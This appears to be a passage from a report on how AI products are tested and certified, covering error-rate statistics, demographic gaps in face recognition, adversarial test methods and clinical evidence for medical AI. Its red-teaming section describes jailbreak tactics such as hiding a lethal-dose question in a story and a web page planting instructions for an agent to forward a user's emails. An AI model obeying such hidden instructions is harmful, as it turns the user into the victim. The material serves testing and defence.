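Accreditation bodies assess testing laboratories against the international standard ISO/IEC 17025. The standard requires a laboratory to use methods that are valid for the purpose and to validate any method it develops or adapts, for instance by comparing the results with those of another method or by checking how they change when conditions vary. The laboratory must be able to trace its measurements through an unbroken chain of calibrations to a recognised reference. Its records must be detailed enough for someone to repeat the test under conditions close to the original. It must evaluate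 the uncertainty of its results and, before it declares a pass or a fail, have a rule for taking that uncertainty into account. It must agree this rule with the customer beforehand unless the specification already contains one.

A laboratory that tests face verification can do most of this. An international standard defines the error rates, the software normally gives the same score for the same two photos, and a record of the photos, version and threshold lets someone else rerun the test. A chatbot is much harder to test. Because its answers vary, the laboratory must decide how often to repeat each question and report the spread of results. Someone must also mark the answers, and two markers may disagree. If another AI model does the marking, the laboratory has to validate that model too, and its developer may update it between two tests.

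Traceability is probably the weakest point in laboratory testing of AI products. A helmet laboratory can calibrate its sensor against a national measurement standard, but no such reference exists for fairness or the quality of medical advice. So two laboratories can each follow their own procedure and still give the same product different scores, with no way to tell which is right.

CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a report from the European standardisation bodies, notes that nobody can test software exhaustively. For this reason, notified bodies under the EU's earlier medical device rules expected software makers to submit their whole quality management system for assessment, even when they had chosen a procedure based on examining the product. The current rules don't require this, but CEN-CENELEC know of no maker of software devices that relies on the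 product-based procedures. Since a test can cover only a sample, the laboratory has to work out how large that sample must be.

### How many trials a pass mark needs

Suppose the false match rate must be below 1 in 10,000 and the laboratory wants 95 per cent confidence. Let p be the true rate and n the number of comparisons between different people. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of no false matches is (1 − p)^n. A product exactly at the limit should have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing, so the laboratory solves (1 − 0.0001)^n = 0.05, which gives n = 29,956. A product meets the requirement if it completes 29,956 comparisons without a false match. For a test with no errors, n is approximately 3/p.

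If the plan allows one false match, the laboratory needs about 47,400 comparisons to reach the same confidence. It has to choose the plan before it starts. If it begins with 29,956 comparisons and extends the test only after seeing an error, the probability of passing a product whose false match rate is exactly at the limit rises from 5 to nearly 8 per cent.

The 95 per cent means that a product at the limit would fail the test 95 times in 100. A product that passes is not necessarily 95 per cent likely to comply, because that likelihood also depends on how many bad products come to the laboratory.

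A laboratory can make two kinds of wrong decision. It can pass a bad product, at the public's expense, or fail a good one, at the maker's. A test that allows no errors keeps the first risk low but is very hard on makers. A product with a true rate of 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, would pass only about 22 per cent of the time. To have a 95 per cent chance of passing, the maker would need a true rate of about 1 in 584,000. A larger test that tolerates some errors protects the public equally well at the limit and treats the maker more fairly:

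| True false match rate | Chance of passing: 29,956 comparisons, no errors allowed | Chance of passing: 255,000 comparisons, up to 17 errors allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 (twice the limit) | 0.25% | Close to zero |
| 1 in 10,000 (the limit) | 5% | 5% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 22% | 90% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 55% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 74% | Over 99.9% |

Larger tests also benefit the public. A maker facing the small test can improve its odds of passing by raising the threshold, but the product will then lock out more genuine customers.

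The maker can also resubmit a product that fails. A product exactly at the limit has a 5 per cent chance of passing each time, so it has a 23 per cent chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts. A certificate is much weaker evidence if nobody knows how many times the product failed before, including at other laboratories.

Testing for missed matches takes far fewer trials because the tolerable rate is usually much higher. A laboratory can show with the same confidence that the software wrongly rejects fewer than 5 per cent of customers by testing only 59 people, provided there are no errors.

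### Why the same people cannot count twice

This arithmetic assumes that the comparisons are independent. To make 29,956 comparisons without using anyone twice, a laboratory would need 59,912 volunteers. Pairing everyone with everyone else would take only 246 volunteers, who form 30,135 pairs, but those comparisons would not be independent because they reuse the same 246 faces.

Suppose 1 person in 100 has a face that the software confuses with 1 in every 100 other faces, and the software makes no other mistakes. The overall false match rate is then about 1 in 5,000, twice the limit. If no errors are allowed, this product would pass about once in 400 tests with 30,135 independent pairs. With 246 volunteers all paired with one another, it would pass about once in 10 tests, mostly because the laboratory might not have recruited anyone with such a face.

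Taking ten photos of each volunteer doesn't solve this problem. The laboratory can recruit more people, or it can calculate the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling people instead of pairs of photos, which usually gives a wider and more realistic margin of error. The same problem affects tests of other products. A thousand X-rays from fifty patients, or a thousand chatbot questions that reword the same fifty, provide much less evidence than a thousand independent cases would.

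### Why each group needs its own sample

The best face recognition software is now very accurate overall. In a 2026 demonstration, algorithms used a 2014 photo of Grother in full profile to find his 2004 portrait in a gallery of 12 million people. NIST's one-to-one results still depend on the kind of photo. In a March 2026 update, the newest algorithm from the company ROC had the fourth-lowest rate of missed matches for police mugshots and the fifth-lowest for border photos, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

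A product can work well on average but badly for a particular group. NIST divides people into 50 groups, by five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes. It tests each algorithm at one threshold, set to give an overall false match rate of about 1 in 33,000. Grother reports that an algorithm from the company Innovatrics, dated March 2023, had a false match rate of about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. Even the Polish rate is worse than the overall one, presumably because the overall figure includes pairs who look less alike. The rate for the Nigerian women is more than 200 times the rate for the Polish men. If a bank used this algorithm, an elderly Nigerian woman would have far less protection against an impostor of similar age and background than a young Polish man would.

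In 2019 NIST found differences between demographic groups in most of the face recognition algorithms it tested, and Grother reports that this is still true of most submissions, though the size of the difference varies widely. Differences in false matches occur even with excellent photos. NIST suggests that one cause may be too few examples of a group in the training data. Grother observes that some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces, which fits that explanation. Missed matches often have a simpler cause, such as poor lighting of dark skin or a camera that nobody adjusts for very tall or short people. A laboratory should therefore report false matches and missed matches separately for each group, because a better camera may reduce missed matches but do little about false ones.

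A mixed sample can miss a gap like this. If only 50 of 30,000 comparisons were between elderly Nigerian women, those 50 would show no errors about half the time, even at a false match rate of 1 in 72. To hold each of NIST's 50 groups to a limit of 1 in 10,000, a laboratory needs 29,956 error-free comparisons in every group, or about 1.5 million in total. But a product with a true rate of 1 in a million in every group, a hundredth of the limit, would pass all 50 tests only about 22 per cent of the time. A sensible plan would therefore use larger samples and allow some errors.

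NIST can work on this scale because it has government photo archives. A commercial laboratory that recruits volunteers will have to test fewer groups or accept a looser limit for each. Whoever writes the specification should set the groups and limits before the test, because the laboratory can't fail a product for its performance on a group it didn't sample.

### Reporting the result and deciding

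After the run, the laboratory applies the rule it fixed at the start. NIST's *Ongoing MINEX Evaluation Results* describes an older test of fingerprint software in which the limit for missed matches was 1 per cent. NIST made 125,000 comparisons of prints from the same person, so a measured rate below 0.954 per cent gave 95 per cent confidence that the true rate was below the limit. A product with a measured rate of 0.97 per cent was below the limit, but not by enough to give that confidence. With only 1,000 independent comparisons, a product could have made no more than four errors, or 0.4 per cent, to reach the same confidence.

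If a product's result falls within the margin of error around the pass threshold, a scheme can fail the product, which favours the public, pass it, which favours the maker, or test it further if the original plan allows for that. The test report should state which rule applied, the product version, the threshold, the test conditions, the make-up of the sample and the number of errors in each group. Without these details, a buyer can't tell whether the test resembled their own use.

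NIST publishes error rates but does not certify products or set a pass mark, so the bank must decide what rate it can accept. The FIDO Alliance sets one limit for everyone, which is easier for buyers, but a limit that suits unlocking a phone may not suit opening a bank account.

### Duties with no pass mark

Nobody has yet found a good limit for some of the Act's requirements, including human oversight. The people who supervise a high-risk system must be able to understand its limitations, intervene and override it. The seven checks that Buscemi and colleagues list for human oversight are all controls. An assessor can confirm that an override exists, that the company has put someone in charge and that the system keeps logs. In the Scania example, the entry for manual override is about engineers being able to overrule the software during development, but the check is about taking control during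 operation.

An override is of little use if the supervisor doesn't notice the mistake. Grother describes police searches in which the software always returns a fixed number of candidates, eight in his example, however poor the scores. If the suspect is not in the database, every candidate is wrong and the human reviewer is the only safeguard. But people are bad at comparing unfamiliar faces, and far worse at it than software, especially when they are tired, untrained or short of time. Police in Michigan and New Jersey arrested Robert Williams and Nijeer Parks after face searches wrongly matched them.

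A laboratory could partly measure oversight by planting wrong answers among the right ones and counting how many the reviewers catch. The result would hold only for reviewers with similar training, screens and workloads, which the customer usually controls rather than the provider. There is also no agreed figure for how many mistakes a reviewer should catch.

Another reason it is hard to set a pass mark for risk management is that someone must judge which risks are acceptable. In *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, Schuett (2022) interprets Article 9 of the draft law as a backup for risks that remain even when a system meets all the other requirements, which the provider must reduce to an acceptable level. A laboratory can estimate how often a system will cause a given harm, but whether that is acceptable depends on how much good the system does and who suffers when it fails.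 The provider has to make that judgement and, where a notified body is involved, defend it.

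## How does an adversarial test work, and when can it stop?

The false match rate of face verification software covers only strangers who show their own face. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) points out that this rate does not measure how well the software resists someone who tries to fool it. To test that, a laboratory has to attack the product and decide when it has attacked for long enough.

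### From threat model to retest

Testers start with a threat model, a statement of who might attack or misuse the system, with what skill, access and resources, and for what purpose. For the bank's app, the attacker might be a thief with a stolen passport, the owner's holiday photos from social media and a week to spare. The testers use the threat model to decide which attacks to try and which failures matter. A foreign intelligence service might also be able to defeat the app, but the bank may decide not to plan for that.

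The next decision is how much access the testers get. Testers who see only its outputs use the product as a customer would. Those who also get internal data, such as similarity scores or a chatbot's standing instructions, can see how close a failed attack came. Testers who have the model's full weights can calculate which change to an input will push the model furthest towards a mistake, or retrain a copy so that it stops refusing. More access speeds up the search, and finding nothing is then stronger evidence that the product resists attack. An attack that requires the weights is less of a threat if the developer keeps them secret, although attacks developed on one model often work on others.

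The developer and the testers also agree on a scope, which can leave some attacks untested. The FIDO Alliance's programme for face verification tests whether a selfie matches a passport photo, and a separate certification covers whether the passport is genuine. A thief who put their own photo in a forged passport would match the photo, but testers who kept to the scope would not try this.

Both people and automated tools then search for failures. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, by Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), describes manual testing as slow, expensive and inconsistent, and favours having software do most of the work under human direction. For example, a person might notice that the medicines chatbot becomes less careful when the user claims to be a nurse, and a tool can then try a thousand versions of that claim. Tools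 mostly explore the areas people point them at, so they reduce the labour of testing more than they reduce the need for people to think of what to test.

When an attack seems to work, the testers repeat it in case the product failed by chance. Errors in marking matter here as they do in product tests, and Srivastava and colleagues suggest reporting error rates for the adversarial test as well as the product.

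Testers also need to check failed attacks. If a product rejects a gelatine fingerprint that no scanner could read, the rejection is not evidence that the product is secure. The FIDO Alliance therefore requires laboratories to validate their forgeries, for instance by showing that the forgeries fool a different system with its forgery detection switched off.

The testers then rate each confirmed failure by how much harm it could do, how many people it could affect and how easily someone else could repeat it. After the developer repairs the failure, the testers rerun the original attack and try variations, since a filter that blocks one wording may miss a paraphrase. They should also rerun the ordinary product tests, because a chatbot that refuses every question about doses would resist the attack but be useless to doctors.

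### What the attacks look like

Some attackers change an input so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but the model makes a different decision. A few stickers on a road sign might make a car's software misread it. These attacks work because a model can rely on patterns in the data that people ignore.

In a presentation attack on a biometric system, the attacker holds a forgery, such as a printed photo, a mask or a fingertip made of modelling clay, up to the camera or sensor. In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds a stolen or computer-generated video straight into the software. A laboratory that tests only presentation attacks won't learn whether the system can resist injection attacks.

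Chatbot users may disguise a harmful request, for example by putting a question about a lethal dose in a short story, or spread it over several innocent-looking questions. Others change the text characters in ways a reader can't see. Srivastava and colleagues cite a study in which such tricks got past some widely used filters up to 100 per cent of the time.

An AI agent can also come across instructions that someone has hidden in the material it reads. For example, a web page might contain an instruction for any visiting agent to forward the user's emails. The user is then the victim, and the attacker needs no account with the product. A threat model that covers only malicious users would miss this attack.

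### What a failed search proves

One successful attack proves a weakness, but a failed search shows only that these testers found none with the access and time they had. By the same arithmetic as for false matches, if a laboratory makes 2,995 independent attempts and all fail, it can be 95 per cent confident that attempts of that kind succeed less than once in 1,000 times. This holds only for attempts drawn in the same way as those in the test. Customers come across bad answers more or less at random, whereas an attacker looks for the one approach that works.

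ETSI's *Cyber Security (CYBER); Methods and Protocols for Security; Part 3* (2025), a European standards specification, allows for tests that end in a verdict of "indeterminate". Its example is a test of whether a product is "secure", which nobody can determine without knowing who the attacker is and where the product will operate. Established security schemes avoid this problem by assessing only how much effort the easiest successful attack requires.

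### Grading the effort an attack needs

Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, has the most developed procedure for adversarial testing. IPA, Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency, explains it in a guide to version 3.1 of the standard. The evaluator reads the product's documents, notes areas of concern, and searches public sources and the design for possible weaknesses. The evaluator then discards any weakness that cannot arise under the product's stated operating conditions. For each remaining weakness, the evaluator plans an attack, estimates its difficulty in points, and carries it out unless it is obviously too difficult to matter. If the attack succeeds, the evaluator recalculates the points from the actual effort.

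The points come from five factors. Time scores 0 if the attack takes less than a day and 4 if it takes between two weeks and a month. Expertise scores 0 for a layperson, 3 for a proficient person and 6 for an expert. Knowledge of the product scores 0 if it is public and 7 if it is sensitive. Access scores from 0 (unlimited) to 10 (difficult), and equipment from 0 (standard) to 7 (made to order).

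In IPA's example, an expert breaks into a product within two weeks by modifying an attack tool from the internet. The attack scores 2 points for time, 6 for expertise and 4 for the modified tool, 12 in total. At the three lowest of the standard's seven assurance levels, a product has to withstand attacks worth up to 9 points, so this product passes despite the successful attack. At the fourth level, it fails because it has to withstand attacks worth up to 13 points.

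ETSI sets out how the points translate into grades, including those in the EU's cybersecurity law:

| Points the easiest successful attack needs | Strongest attacker the product resists | EU assurance level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | None rated | Basic |
| 10 to 13 | Basic | Substantial |
| 14 to 19 | Enhanced-basic | High |
| 20 to 24 | Moderate | High |
| 25 or more | High | High |

The EU's "high" level spans three of these rows, so a buyer who is worried about capable attackers needs to ask which one applies.

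Under this method, a chatbot's score can fall even if its developer changes nothing. Suppose an expert spends three weeks finding wording that makes the medicines chatbot describe a lethal dose. The attack scores 4 for time, 6 for expertise and 0 for the other factors, because anyone can use the chatbot from an ordinary laptop. The total of 10 means the chatbot resists a basic attacker. If the expert then posts the wording online, anyone can copy it in a minute, so the score falls to 0 and the chatbot no longer resists even a basic attacker. ETSI warns of the same effect in other products, which may resist a high-level attacker at release but only a basic one later.

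Smartcard evaluators deal with this by scoring an attack twice and adding the scores. Under ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a draft update from the EU's cybersecurity agency, one score covers working out the attack and the other covers repeating it from written instructions. An attack that takes over a month to develop and less than an hour to repeat gets 5 points for time. If repeating it also takes over a month, it gets 13. Most attacks that rely on wording would be quick to repeat, which suggests that a developer shouldn't take much comfort from how long the first tester needed.

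Assigning the points takes a good deal of judgement. The evaluator must justify them, and the developer can challenge them. If the two can't agree, the certification body decides.

A certificate also does not cover attackers above its level. FMV, the defence agency that houses Sweden's certification body, explains that an evaluation against basic attackers would not consider attacks that need moderate potential or more. The evaluator has to report leftover weaknesses only from the next category up. The stated operating conditions also limit what is tested. If the developer of an AI agent stated that customers would let it read only trusted documents, an evaluator following these rules would not test for hidden instructions, and the certificate would offer no assurance to a customer who connected the agent to the web.

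### Measuring forged faces and fingers

Biometric laboratories can measure how often an attack succeeds because they can make many similar forgeries. Under ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for this testing, they measure the share of forgeries that the product accepts, separately for each type of forgery. A type consists of forgeries that copy different people's features but are made in the same way, such as gelatine fingers made from one recipe. The standard sets no pass mark, so certification schemes set their own.

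For a FIDO certificate, the laboratory picks 14 types, six of them simple and eight more demanding. It recruits 15 volunteers and makes one forgery of each type for each volunteer, 210 in all. Four of the demanding types must target the particular technology in the product, which brings in some of the flexibility of a real attacker. The limits in the January 2025 version are:

| Product | Most forgeries it may accept, for each type | Across all types |
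|---|---|---|
| Biometric component of a login device, lower levels | 15% | No separate limit |
| Biometric component of a login device, higher levels | 7% | No separate limit |
| Face verification for remote identity checks | 7% | Under 4% |

Face verification needs a limit on the acceptance rate for each type of forgery as well as on the overall rate. Suppose a product accepts half the masks of one type and no other forgeries. If the laboratory tries every type equally often, the overall rate is 3.6 per cent, which is within the overall limit, but a thief would choose that type of mask. The product would fail the limit for that type. The overall limit is still needed to reject products that are slightly weak against every type.

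These numbers are conventions that the FIDO Alliance has changed several times. A 2018 draft allowed 20 per cent for most types and up to 50 per cent for the others. The limit became 7 per cent in 2020, and the Alliance added the 15 per cent level in 2021. The laboratory must also send the developer its recipes and materials well before the test. This makes results from different laboratories easier to compare, but real attackers give no notice, and developers can tune their detection to the forgeries they know will be used.

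Published results can be hard to interpret. In 2025, the German laboratory TÜVIT tested BioID's software under ISO/IEC 30107-3 and an older version of the FIDO requirements. The software correctly classified 99.7 per cent of presentations as genuine or forged, according to Biometric Update's *BioID biometric liveness detection 99.7% successful in certification refresh*. This high score combines the results for genuine customers and attackers. A bank would want to know how the errors divide between the two groups, and whether they all involved one type of mask.

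Laboratory testing for injection attacks is newer. The FIDO Alliance asks the developer to document its protections and the laboratory to check the documents, and leaves open whether later versions of its requirements will include actual attacks. Other schemes have moved faster. iProov (2025), which sells face verification, reports that its product passed an accredited laboratory's test in September 2025 at the "high" level of a European specification for injection attacks. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that the Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, added injection detection to its criteria in 2026 to match new US government guidelines.

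### Why the number of attempts matters

A 7 per cent limit on the success rate of each attempt gives less protection when a thief can try repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 7 per cent, the chance is about 30 per cent over five attempts. The FIDO Alliance requires face verification products to stop a user after five attempts, but laboratories normally switch this restriction off during testing. A bank that allowed 50 attempts would be running the same certified software, but a thief whose mask worked on 7 per cent of attempts would get in about 97 per cent of the time.

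Chatbots often have much lower rates for each attempt and far more attempts. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability 0.1 per cent:

| Independent attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% |

Two laboratories testing the same attack on the same product could truthfully report very different success rates, one 0.1 per cent and the other 63 per cent, if they allowed different numbers of attempts. A success rate therefore means little without the number of attempts. Buyers also need to know how many attempts an attacker could make in practice, which depends on the price, any limits on use, and whether the provider closes suspicious accounts.

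Real attempts are not independent, however, and assuming that they are can overstate or understate the chance of success. Imagine that 1 wording in 100 works a tenth of the time and the others never work. The average success rate is again 0.1 per cent. Someone who tries 1,000 different wordings once each has a 63 per cent chance of success, as in the table. Someone who picks one wording at random and repeats it 1,000 times has only about a 1 per cent chance, because the wording they picked probably never works.

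Attackers also learn from partial answers which approaches are promising, so their later attempts are better. Once they find a wording that works, they can reuse it and share it. Defenders learn from these attempts too, and may block the account after a few suspicious messages. The formula shows why a small rate doesn't guarantee safety, but it can't predict how a determined attacker will fare.

Srivastava and colleagues add that a success rate measured in one session may not be reproducible, so they recommend averaging over several runs. They also warn against comparing products on this figure alone. The success rates for a banking chatbot attacked with questions about banking and one attacked with questions about explosives come from different tests.

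### Stopping rules

The simplest stopping rule is to fix the time budget in advance. PSA Certified (2024) describes its scheme for the security components of chips in connected devices as a fixed-time laboratory evaluation. ENISA's guidance for the most demanding smartcard evaluations allows about three person-months for testing a new chip and one to three for a product built on a certified chip. Evaluators may depart from this if they explain why. A fixed budget lets developers plan and gives every product roughly the same scrutiny, which is probably why commercial schemes favour it.

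*The public domain* (2009), a jtsec presentation on Common Criteria evaluations, describes a laboratory's resources as "unfortunately limited" and a real attacker's as unlimited. Smartcard evaluators can partly make up for this gap by extrapolating. If they have recovered part of a secret key and can show how long the rest would take, they may score the complete attack without finishing it. They need measurements to support the estimate, and a lucky guess doesn't count. Extrapolating from a chatbot that has almost given a harmful answer is much harder, because nobody has a reliable theory of how many more attempts it would take.

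Testers can instead work until the first success and report how long it took. This roughly measures the effort an attack takes, but a single measurement is very noisy. Suppose that a success takes 40 hours on average and is equally likely at any moment. There is about a 22 per cent chance that it comes in the first 10 hours, and about the same chance that it takes more than 60. One product could easily appear six times as hard to break as another that is equally strong. Averaging the times of several teams working separately would give a steadier figure. If no attack succeeds, the test has no end point. If testers stop at the first success, they learn nothing about any other weaknesses.

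A third approach is to continue until new findings become rare. Suppose the testers have recorded 200 successful attacks, and six kinds of attack have turned up only once. The chance that the next success will be of a new kind is then about 6 in 200, or 3 per cent, according to a method devised by Alan Turing and I. J. Good. This is the only one of the three rules meant to measure what the search has missed, but it covers only what the same testers would find by carrying on in the same way. New findings also become rare when a team runs out of ideas, and a new member or tool can then lead to more.

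A sensible plan might set a minimum testing time and extend it whenever a serious new kind of failure turns up near the end. Extending an adversarial test doesn't help a bad product pass, as it can in a product test, because a confirmed attack stays on the record. Whatever the stopping rule, the report should state the testers' hours, skills and access, since "no failures found" is meaningless without that information.

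### Can red teaming become a standard method?

Critics argue that AI red teaming is not yet a method in the way that a helmet drop test is. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, write that it "lacks a coherent theoretical foundation". Red teaming usually aims for coverage, a full view of the harms a system could cause, but nobody has a list of all possible harms to measure progress against. Kennedy and colleagues also discuss the complaint that developers' own teams know too much about the product, resemble one another too closely, and look for the harms their employer has already named.

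They propose recruiting the public as testers. In an exercise with NIST in 2024, 457 people enrolled to attack three language models, for instance by trying to make a meal planner give dangerous advice about food. Another exercise, with Singapore's government, tested for cultural bias in nine countries and their languages. Several of the paper's authors work for Humane Intelligence, the non-profit that ran the exercises, so they have an interest in the idea. The idea is still plausible, because a tester from Jakarta may well recognise an insult that a team in California would miss. But while a larger crowd widens the search, it doesn't show how much remains unsearched, and volunteers may not have the expertise to judge whether an answer about chemistry is dangerous.

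In April 2025 ISO/IEC (2025) registered a project on red teaming as part 7 of a series on testing AI. It is to cover terminology, choosing objectives, planning, carrying out the tests and documenting the findings, for all types of AI system. DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7* (2025), a project page from the German standards body, lists it as an approved work item, which is an early stage. ISO/IEC (2025) published part 2, on choosing tests according to risk, in November 2025. In April 2026 Singapore announced a proposal for part 8, which deals with systems that generate text. ISO/IEC describe part 8 as building on part 7, which still has to be finished.

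Agreed terms and reports would help buyers see whether two products had faced similar attacks. But the planned guidance on red teaming is technology-agnostic, so it is unlikely to specify how many attempts are enough for a medicines chatbot or how many successes are too many. Smartcard evaluators reached that level of detail by sharing their experience of real attacks and agreeing how to score them. AI testers have public catalogues of attacks, such as MITRE ATLAS, but no agreed scores for them, and a score for an attack on a language model might be out of date within weeks.

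## What have tests found in medical, driving and business AI products?

Products with one defined use are the easiest to test, because people can agree beforehand on what counts as a failure. Medicine has the best public record. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists the AI devices it has authorised and publishes a summary of the evidence for most of them. The list had about 1,450 devices by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Europe has no such list (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, 2025), so most of the figures on medical devices below are American.

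### What regulators ask to see

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Makers of the riskiest devices must supply clinical evidence, but most AI devices are in the middle class. Their makers usually use the 510(k) route, showing that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market in its intended use, technology and test performance. This doesn't require a study on patients. The older device may have reached the market the same way, so a new one can be several comparisons away from any clinical evidence. If nothing similar is on sale, the maker must show safety and effectiveness directly. The maker of the medicines chatbot would probably have to do this, since the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device that uses generative AI by June 2026.

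In non-binding draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommends considerably more than the 510(k) route requires. It advises makers to set the pass criteria before the study, keep the test data away from the developers, and take those data from hospitals that did not supply the training data, perhaps at least three in different parts of the US. The FDA also warns about software that rejects poor images before analysing them. If a skin app refuses 20 of every 100 photos as too blurred, it might get 95 per cent of the rest right. But if the refused photos were the difficult cases, and the app would have got them all wrong, its accuracy across all 100 would be only 76 per cent.

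EU law looks stricter. Article 61 of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) normally requires makers to base their claim of conformity on clinical data. The MDCG's *Guidance on Clinical Evaluation (MDR)/Performance Evaluation (IVDR) of Medical Device Software* (2020), from a group that represents the member states, divides the evidence for software into three parts. The maker of a program that reads mammograms, for example, would show that the patterns it looks for are associated with cancer, that it detects them accurately and reliably, and that the results are useful for the women it is meant for.

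These data can come from studies of an equivalent device. A maker can also argue that clinical data are not appropriate for its product and rely on laboratory tests instead. The notified body then has to judge that argument. *Clinical Evaluation Based on Non-Clinical Data* (2026), a position paper from Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies, describes what notified bodies look for.

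Neither regulator normally requires proof that patients live longer or recover faster. The MDCG reasons that software may help by providing accurate information, and that the outcome then depends on the treatment available.

### How many devices had a study on new patients

In a retrospective study, researchers run the device on archived cases. In a prospective study, they write the plan first and then collect new cases, including the blurred scans and unusual patients that someone may have removed from an archive.

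Reviews of FDA documents have found that prospective testing is rare. Windecker and colleagues found some kind of clinical study for 56 per cent of devices and an explicit statement that none had been done for 24 per cent. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* (Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu, 2025) covered only that specialty. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to read the summaries, and its readings matched those of human readers at least four times in five. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) was based on a search for registered trials.

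| Review | Devices examined | Prospective testing reported |
|---|---|---|
| Windecker and colleagues | 903 | 53 (6%) |
| Sivakumar and colleagues | 717, all in radiology | 33 (5%) |
| Li and colleagues | 1,227 | About 10% |
| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 1,357 | 34 linked to a registered trial (2.5%) |

The true shares may be somewhat higher, because half of the clinical studies that Windecker and colleagues found did not state their design, and Abulibdeh and colleagues counted only trials that the FDA's pages linked to. But Li and colleagues found that the share of devices tested prospectively, on new patients, stayed at about 10 per cent from 1995 to 2025, while the share tested at more than one site rose from 20 to over 50 per cent.

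The samples are also small. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, a review of 691 devices, found a median sample size of 300 among those that reported one. If 30 of 300 patients have the disease and the device finds 27 of them, its measured sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) is 90 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 73 to 98 per cent. A sample like that can't show whether the device works equally well for men and women. Fewer than a third of the clinical studies in Windecker and colleagues' review gave separate information by sex.

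Only three of the 1,357 devices had a linked trial whose main measure was an outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death or serious illness. Abulibdeh and colleagues call this a profound validation gap. That criticism is fair for software that influences treatment, but a trial that counts deaths would be a poor use of money for a program that outlines an organ on a scan to save a technician ten minutes. Testing that program with a technician would be more useful, but makers rarely do that either. Sivakumar and colleagues found that only 56 of the 717 radiology devices had been tested with a human operator, although most AI devices are meant to assist one.

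Weak clinical evidence may lead to more recalls of AI medical devices, but this is hard to establish. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) linked 60 of 950 devices to recalls, and 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of clearance. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that makers had recalled 7.8 per cent of devices without a clinical study and 2.6 per cent of those with one.

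However, makers had recalled 12.1 per cent of the devices that included hardware and only 2.1 per cent of those that were pure software, and some of those recalls presumably had nothing to do with the AI. When Ren and colleagues allowed for such differences, the estimated chance of recall within a year for a typical device was 4.9 per cent without a study and 3.7 per cent with one, with margins of error that overlap heavily. Makers had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with reported problems in how people used them, compared with 31 of the other 872. Testing the software alone would miss most such problems.

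### A sepsis alarm in a new hospital

Epic, which makes hospital records software, also supplied a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported that the model scored a patient with sepsis higher than one without it between 76 and 83 per cent of the time. When researchers tested it on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital, in a study published in 2021, the figure was 63 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Abulibdeh and colleagues write that the model missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18 per cent of all patients in hospital.

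Epic had released the model without FDA clearance, so the 510(k) route was not at fault, but a test on archived cases could easily have missed the problem too. A model can learn features of a hospital that have little to do with the disease. The FDA gives the example of skin photos with a ruler beside the melanomas. Software trained on those photos may learn to look for the ruler, and it will then do well on any test photos from the same clinic. The sepsis model's failure was probably due mostly to test data that did not resemble the hospitals where the model was used. Testing on more patients from the original hospitals would have given a more precise figure, but it would still have been wrong for Michigan.

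### Testing the product and testing it in use

The best evidence for a medical AI product comes from a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or AI-supported screening. In the AI-supported group, according to Lund University, software marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two of them read it.

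Radiologists using AI detected 80.5 per cent of the breast cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent for those without it. Both groups cleared 98.5 per cent of the women who did not have cancer, so the extra detections did not come with more false alarms. The gain was larger for women with extremely dense breasts, whose scans are harder to read. Radiologists detected 71.1 per cent of cancers in these women with AI and 60 per cent without it (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026).

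The trial's main measure was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings and which include some that the screening missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, according to HealthDay (2026), or roughly 82 cases against 93. The trial aimed to show that screening with AI was not appreciably worse by this measure, and it did. It didn't show that AI was better, because a gap of 11 cases could easily arise by chance. Interval cancers are so rare that even a trial of this size can't reliably detect a 12 per cent reduction.

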